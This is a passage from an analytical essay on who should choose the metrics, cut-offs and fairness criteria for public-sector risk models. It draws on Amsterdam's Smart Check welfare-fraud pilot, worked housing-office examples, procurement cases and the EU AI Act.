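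Amsterdam's model was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The labels recorded what city employees had concluded, so if employees had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

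### What a cut-off of 0.56 meant

The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. If the scores had been calibrated probabilities, this cut-off would have implied, by the cost formula, that a needless investigation (a false positive) was 0.56/0.44, or about 1.3, times as bad as missing an application that deserved investigation.

That reading would be wrong because the scores were not calibrated for ordinary applicants. Over half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such a high share of investigation-worthy cases will tend to score ordinary applicants too high.

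A rough correction shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applicants were investigation-worthy, and that the two sets of people were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. To convert these to odds for ordinary applicants, multiply by 7/93:

56/44 × 7/93 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. A cut-off of 9% would imply that missing a case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, so the city would seem to care far more about missed cases than the figure of 0.56 suggests. If only 3% of ordinary applicants were investigation-worthy, the ratio would be about 25. Neither figure tells us what the city really thought, because nobody knows the true share and people under investigation probably differ from other applicants in other ways too.

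An official asked to approve a cut-off of 0.56 would therefore have had little idea what they were approving. Technical staff had to turn the scores into realistic risks before anyone could sensibly decide how much risk justified an investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives the city's reasons for its fairness criterion but none for its cut-off.

### Four measures of fairness

The first model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

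| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that looks worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate (share wrongly flagged among people who were not investigation-worthy) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

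Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530, 177 of them wrongly. A flag was more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but the model flagged so many of them that a larger number faced a needless investigation. If the city had wanted flags to be equally reliable, it would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people and tried to correct it in the opposite direction.

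The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were investigation-worthy. These shares are so high that the table probably covers people who had already been investigated, not ordinary applicants. Because the shares differ, no imperfect model could have made the two groups equal on every measure.

The city chose to equalise the third measure, the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the second measure as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions.

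This is a sensible argument, but the chosen criterion has an odd consequence. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged exactly 13.7% of each group. A smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had done nothing to deserve an investigation, so the false positive rate, which counts mistakes only among such applicants, would be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. Someone who thinks fairness is owed to each innocent applicant, rather than to the group as a whole, would still object.

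The table is good evidence for the first premise, that data and technique do not determine which fairness criterion to use. Technical staff could calculate every figure in it, but the city had to decide which one mattered, and did so by considering who would be harmed.

The City of Amsterdam's general guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), recommends involving more people in this decision. It advises teams to discuss the definition of fairness with data scientists, decision-makers and a representative sample of the people the model may affect. Its decision tree leads to the city's chosen measure if the system can hurt people and the team is concerned about everyone in a group, whether or not they deserve to be flagged. But the team must first decide whether it trusts its labels, which is difficult for Smart Check because the city had admitted that its labels were partly subjective. Three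 of the four measures in the table rely on those labels to determine who was wrongly flagged.

### Correcting the bias and testing the model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and investigators reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which organisations rarely do before adopting such a model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

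The team tried to correct only the bias by nationality, using a method called reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data are investigation-worthy. Counting each of those 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 makes the group look evenly split. Doing the same for Western applicants removes the overall difference between the groups from the data, so the program has less reason to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of a problem. (The numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in these directions.)

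After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two nationality groups in how reliable a flag was had grown. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap too. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

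This supports the second premise, that such choices create winners and losers. The city decided to protect people with a migration background, which may well have been the right priority. But nobody decided that parents should be worse off as a result, because nobody had checked how the change would affect them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem, in which a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

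The next step was a live pilot, in which a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had planned to start in March 2023, but published accounts give different dates for the pilot. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's online Algorithm Register gives April to July, the city's research platform gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Perhaps the city began in the spring with a limited set of applications, which caseworkers also reviewed, and used the model for all new applications from June. That would fit the journalists' description of a limited start as well as their statement that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check.

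In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The city also investigated more people than before but was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Such an error would be unsurprising given how many of the training cases were positive. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women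 alike. The same relative gap would be stronger evidence of bias if the model made mistakes more often.

*Slimme Check* (2024), from the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results more favourably. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on the number of investigations because they published detailed results for each group and explained how they got them. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

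Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, cancelled it in late November 2023, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in the autumn of 2024, which is probably a slip.)

### Who was asked and who decided

The Participation Council was a panel of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and advocates, that advised the city on welfare. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the team explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis, and answered questions. The site's list of topics discussed does not include a choice between fairness criteria.

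After hearing the panel's objections, the team reduced the number of inputs and removed some that could lead to discrimination, including age. But the panel's main objection was to having the model at all. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

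The city went ahead anyway, with the approval of its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. De Koning doubted that the whole panel would ever have supported the project, and thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, since the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud in a recent scandal.

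Elected politicians had little say at this stage either. The city council learned about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was supposed to start, although the project had been running for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

Openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the model. That fairly describes the inputs but not the decision to continue, which went against the panel's advice. The platform also says that the final decision was up to the city council, whose concerns reflected the panel's. This is compatible with IJmker's complaint, because the council heard about the pilot only just before it was due to begin and agreed only after the alderman had cancelled it. By then, 20 months had passed since the panel asked the city to stop.

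Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. This gives some support to the third premise, at least in the version based on accountability. The project team wanted to carry on, and the person who stopped it was the one who had to defend it in public. The case is less helpful on whether affected people should have had the final choice, because that depends on whether they have a right to it, not on how well one model performed.

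The Amsterdam case also shows why the fourth premise needs to specify which stakeholders it refers to. The welfare department wanted the model, and the panel speaking for benefit recipients did not. Both were stakeholders, so telling technical staff to let stakeholders choose would not have settled the disagreement. Like the families in San Francisco, the panel's members wanted something that was not among the options, and picking a fairness criterion or a cut-off was not their main concern.

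Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, and other advocates thought the city should deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients face and its own distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

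The failed pilot doesn't settle whether the panel was right to oppose the model. Van der Vliet said that the risk of discrimination was one of the panel's reasons, but the panel also objected on grounds of rights and proportionality. The pilot couldn't test that objection, which would have applied even to a model that worked perfectly. The case also doesn't show that participation fails, because the panel could only advise. Nobody can say whether the project would have gone better if benefit recipients had controlled it from the start.

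Other systems may also have different results. Smart Check exposed people to investigation, but benefit recipients might have welcomed a model that offered them help. Amsterdam was also unusually careful and open. By contrast, Rotterdam, which had a similar system, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023 the mayor and aldermen proposed withdrawing the ordinance that had set it up, and the city council agreed (City of Amsterdam, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking*, 2024). The city would have to find another way to consult benefit recipients on any similar project.

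### Going back to the caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check and has since left the city, finds the cancellation difficult because it restored a process that had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, and points out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

Berkers is right that cancelling a model is also a choice. A panel that can only object to a new system may leave people with an old one that is just as bad. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the panel had always maintained this.

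However, the pilot results weaken this argument in Amsterdam's case. In live use, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers had been, and it led to more investigations. On that evidence, applicants probably lost little when the city went back to caseworkers. To find out which was fairer, the city would need the model and caseworkers to screen the same applications, and investigators to check the results without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

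## Dividing the decision between technical staff, officials and the public

Knowing that the cut-off was 0.56 gave Amsterdam's officials almost no idea how the model would affect applicants. A common remedy is for technical staff to work out several options and the likely results of each, and for someone else to choose. De Unánue and Sobrino propose this in their twelfth thesis. Their proposal extends Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever acts on them.

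### A menu for the housing office

Suppose the city council decides how many tenants the housing office sees. The technical staff could give the council the following options, based on the ranked list of 1,000 tenants, 200 of whom will lose their homes without help.

| Option | Advisers | Tenants seen | People helped | People missed | Visits wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw names by lot, as now | 2 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 80 |
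| See everyone above 70% risk | 1 | 50 | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| See everyone above 50% risk | 2 | 100 | 70 | 130 | 30 |
| See everyone above 33% risk | 4 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 90 |
| See everyone above 20% risk | 8 | 400 | 160 | 40 | 240 |

Councillors can use this menu without knowing what recall is. They can see, for example, that lowering the cut-off from 50% to 33% would require two more advisers, who would reach 40 more tenants in trouble and make 60 more unnecessary visits. They can defend their choice to voters in the same terms, and the technical staff don't have to guess how bad it is to lose a home.

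The first row shows the office's current practice, which is the standard De Unánue and Sobrino use to judge a model. Without that row, a councillor might blame the model for missing 130 tenants, although the current lottery misses 180. De Unánue and Sobrino add that many organisations resist describing their current practice because it is often embarrassing.

### The power to write the menu

Whoever draws up the options can influence the choice even if every number is accurate, because people often avoid the extremes of a range. A list of 100 tenants looks moderate when the alternatives are 50 and 200, but small when they are 200 and 400.

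Wording also matters, because the technical staff could truthfully say either that 70% of visits under the 50% cut-off go to tenants who would otherwise lose their homes, or that the office misses 65% of such tenants. The heading "People helped" is generous too, since it counts everyone in trouble who gets a visit. If advice saves only half of the homes at risk, the number helped is 35, not 70.

The choice of measures is harder for a council to notice. The Pareto frontier depends on which aims technical staff measured, even if they try to be neutral by presenting every model on it. Suppose they have three models (the numbers are invented).

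| Model | True cases found with 100 visits | Facts needed about each tenant | True cases found among families with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 18 |
| B | 66 | 12 | 16 |
| C | 64 | 15 | 30 |

If the team measures only cases found and tenants' privacy, it drops C, because B does better on both. If it also counts families with children, all three models are on the frontier. A councillor who cared most about children would never see C on the shorter list, even though nobody meant to hide it.

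Measuring more aims helps only up to a point, because one model less often beats another on all of them as their number grows, so the frontier rules out fewer models. De Unánue and Sobrino also count the data sources, the definition of who is in the data and the frequency of retraining among the choices that affect the result. A complete menu of only three targets, four cut-offs, three fairness criteria and five models would have 180 rows. Somebody has to shorten it, which is a difficulty for the twelfth thesis, because a data scientist who selects the rows has already made part of the choice.

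The council can reduce this power but not remove it. It could ask advisers and tenants which outcomes they care about before the team starts looking for models. It could require the team to publish the options it dropped, with reasons, and it could pay someone outside the team to test other options on the same records. It could also insist on a row for having no model, the option that Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted.

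### Buying a system that somebody else designed

A council can ask for a menu of options if its own staff build the model. If it buys a finished product, the seller has usually made most of the choices. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that a government that buys such a system can end up making policy that no one in government has considered.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is a Wisconsin case in which a defendant, Loomis, challenged the use of COMPAS in sentencing. In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, urged the Court not to hear the appeal. He accepted that using gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question", but argued that this was the wrong case to settle it because it was unclear how COMPAS took account of gender. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with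 a group of the same sex. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had discussed whether COMPAS should do this, and conclude that it left the decision to the seller. Wisconsin also had not tested the program on its own population, despite being told to in a report.

This kind of ignorance seems to have been common. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who made public-records requests about six programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithms and substantial detail about how they were developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve or how they would measure its success. Agencies may know more now, but supervising purchases has not necessarily become easier. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* discusses how American local governments can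 review AI proposals that may bypass the usual bidding process.

A design choice can harm people whom the designers hadn't thought about. In 2002, the US Department of Agriculture used a program to look for fraud in food stamps, which help people on low incomes buy food. Based on its results, the department barred several grocery shops that served mainly Muslim East African communities. The program flagged large purchases made minutes apart and purchases for whole-dollar amounts as suspicious. But many customers shopped in groups, made few trips because they had no car, and ordered meat by price instead of weight. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model for all shoppers and separate models for different groups is a policy decision.

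Public purchasing rules are designed to promote low prices and fair competition, not to catch such problems, and generally only losing bidders can challenge a contract. A housing office would do better to state its requirements before inviting bids. It could ask each seller to use the city's own records to report the true cases found, cases missed and visits wasted at several cut-offs. It could also ask to be able to change the cut-off later.

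### Who decides, who can veto and who answers

The menu divides the work but does not say who should choose from it. Four arrangements give that power to different people.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can veto | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators set rules | Elected representatives | Courts, if a rule breaks constitutional or human rights law | The representatives, at the next election |
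| An official decides and publishes reasons | A named official | The politicians in charge, or a court if the reasons are inadequate | The official and those politicians |
| A citizens' panel makes a binding choice | Residents drawn by lot | Nobody, unless the law gives the council or a court a veto | Nobody in particular once the panel has disbanded |
| A standards body sets requirements | Committees of experts | The public authority that recognises the standard | Mainly the company that relies on the standard |

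Legislators have the clearest authority, and they can settle general questions such as whether a city may rank tenants by risk. In Austria, for example, a political promise of training for everyone under 25 overrode the employment service's cut-offs. But a legislature can't study every model agencies use, and it may take years to correct a mistake.

**Officials who publish their reasons** can act faster. American courts can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly, and Mulligan and Bamberger argue that letting a seller make policy choices fails this test. They want agencies to consult technical experts, ideally from a team that serves the whole government, and to make the political choices visible so that the public can respond. They also favour "contestable design", in which the software shows users the settings that depend on values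 and lets them intervene.

This arrangement suits the housing office fairly well. The official could publish the options, the one chosen and the reasons for choosing it, and the council could overrule the choice. The arrangement also fits Himmelreich's preference for improving existing institutions over creating new ones. But the reasons are of little use if the official withholds the evidence, as British ministers did when they raised the NICE threshold.

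**A citizens' panel with binding power** would resemble a jury, in which people drawn by lot hear evidence and reach a decision that others must obey. It would need equivalents of the judge who controls what evidence a jury hears and the higher court that can correct some of its mistakes. The panel's choice of cut-off would affect every tenant in arrears, rather than settling one case as a verdict does, and would commit the city to hiring advisers. If the choice turned out badly, voters could not remove the panel's members. One solution is to let the panel choose among options that the council has agreed to fund, and to let the council reject its choice only by a public vote with reasons. The council would then share responsibility for the result.

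Most participation gives people much less power. According to *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL, developers typically consult affected people only after they have built the product. ECNL helped run a project with Amsterdam on "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. It reports that the city involved residents in the design and changed the system as a result. ECNL's account isn't independent, but the case suggests that early advice can influence a system even if it isn't binding, as it influenced Smart Check's inputs.

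**Standards bodies** are best at questions of method. A committee of statisticians can specify how to test calibration, or how many past cases a test needs, so that each agency doesn't have to work it out alone. But the committee has no special claim to decide how many wasted visits are as bad as a lost home, and tenants can't vote its members out. This limit is important in Europe, where the law gives technical standards a large role.

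### Metrics and thresholds in the EU AI Act

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, and systems for hiring and criminal justice. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds its own model can be both.

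Under the EU AI Act, the provider chooses the metrics. The European Commission's *Article 15* says that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and that its instructions must state the level and the metrics used. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* points out that the Act gives no number, and that the provider must instead test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, treats whether an accuracy threshold is suitable as a judgement that depends on context.

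These rules make the choice visible but leave it largely with technical staff and their employers. A provider might report that its housing model is 80% accurate when a model that flagged nobody would be just as accurate. Such a claim ought to fail the "appropriate" test, but a buyer can spot the problem only by asking which errors the metric counts. The Act does not require the provider to ask tenants which errors matter most.

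Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" more precisely. A system that meets a European standard officially published by the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. A committee that put a minimum accuracy level into a standard could, in practice, set that minimum for much of the market.

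Providers of high-risk systems have few standards to follow for now. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on these systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest. The Spanish supervisory agency AESIA names a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and offers non-binding advice until the final standards are published.

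The Act also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and some private ones must describe:

- how, how often and for how long they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will supervise it
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

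The housing office would have to consider, for instance, what happens to a tenant whom the model wrongly passes over, but it would not have to justify its error-cost ratio or say which fairness criterion it had rejected. The Act's introductory text says deployers could involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment, but does not oblige them to. EU data protection law goes slightly further. When organisations assess a risky use of people's data, it requires them to seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate".

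*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Organisations may now reuse parts of their data protection assessment in their fundamental-rights assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire to simplify the work. The regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

| Systems | Date on which the high-risk rules apply |
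|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as public benefits, hiring and criminal justice | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began to apply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A city that starts using a model before December 2027 may therefore not have to meet these requirements until August 2030, unless it significantly changes the design. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wanted tenants to have a say could object that the delay demands too little of them, though even the full rules would not guarantee tenants a say.

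### Duties to consult in the United States and Germany

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires American federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments from anyone, including the people a rule would affect. But as Mulligan and Bamberger point out, the law exempts agencies' contracts and internal management. An agency that wrote a formal rule about which tenants to help might have to invite comments, but it might not have to if it bought software to rank them instead. The tax authority, the IRS, has relied on a similar distinction, describing its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback during development.

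The exemption makes some sense for office furniture but much less for a risk score, which can affect whom an agency investigates. Congress could narrow it by requiring public comment whenever a purchase would set the target or the cut-off for decisions about individuals.

In Germany, some affected people have more than a right to comment. If a company's employees have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This works partly because employees are easy to identify and already have elected representatives. Advisers could have similar protection if the housing office scored their work, but tenants in arrears have no equivalent body. To give tenants such a right, a city would first have to decide who represents them.

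### When a choice stops fitting

Even if a council chooses well from the available options, it may need to choose again, because acting on a model's predictions changes the records and sometimes the people. Suppose advice prevents eviction for 80% of the tenants who would otherwise lose their homes. In the first year, the office sees the 100 tenants at highest risk. Without advice, 70 of them would have lost their homes, but only 14 do. The technical staff then retrain the model on that year's records without noting who had an appointment.

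The new model estimates a 14% risk for tenants of this kind. The tenants ranked 101st to 200th received no help, and 40% of them lost their homes, so the model ranks similar tenants highest. If the next year brings 1,000 similar tenants, the office will reach 40 tenants in trouble instead of 70, and 24 more households will lose their homes. Retraining on the second year's records would reverse the ranking again.

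Technical staff can prevent this by recording who received help and predicting what would happen without it. To keep that prediction accurate, they may need to leave a few high-risk tenants without appointments. If the office moved ten of its 100 appointments from the highest-risk group to the next one, choosing the tenants at random, it would reach about three fewer people in trouble. Technical staff should not decide alone whether better predictions next year justify that loss, because that is a value judgement.

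Researchers call a model performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. De Unánue and Sobrino consider this a useful goal, but also want institutions to be able to revise their objectives. They are right that stability isn't enough. If prosecutors ignored every case with a low score, those cases would rarely close, and the model would look accurate even though victims would have no reason to be satisfied.

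The population can also change. Suppose the council chose a list of 200 tenants because it considered a missed tenant twice as bad as a wasted visit. After two years, landlords are used to negotiating with the advisers, and every tenant's risk has halved. The same 200 visits now reach 55 people in trouble instead of 110, and the other 145 are wasted. Only the top 50 tenants, with a 40% risk, are still above the 33% cut-off that the council's ratio implies. If the council had fixed the ratio instead of the length of the list, technical staff could have recalculated the cut-off and the list themselves. But the council may need to revise the ratio as well, for example if the city opens more emergency housing and losing a home becomes less harmful.

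De Unánue and Sobrino criticise regulators for concentrating on audits before a system goes into use. The EU's rules go somewhat further by also requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. In 2026 the EU dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Older systems outside the public sector come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, so a change in the population does not bring them under the rules even if it makes the original cut-off a poor one.

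When a council approves a cut-off, it can set a review date and a result that would trigger an earlier review, without waiting for the law. For example, it might ask for a new menu every year, or as soon as fewer than 45% of visits reach someone in trouble. In the example above, that share would have fallen from 55% to about 28%, so the choice would have gone back to the council.
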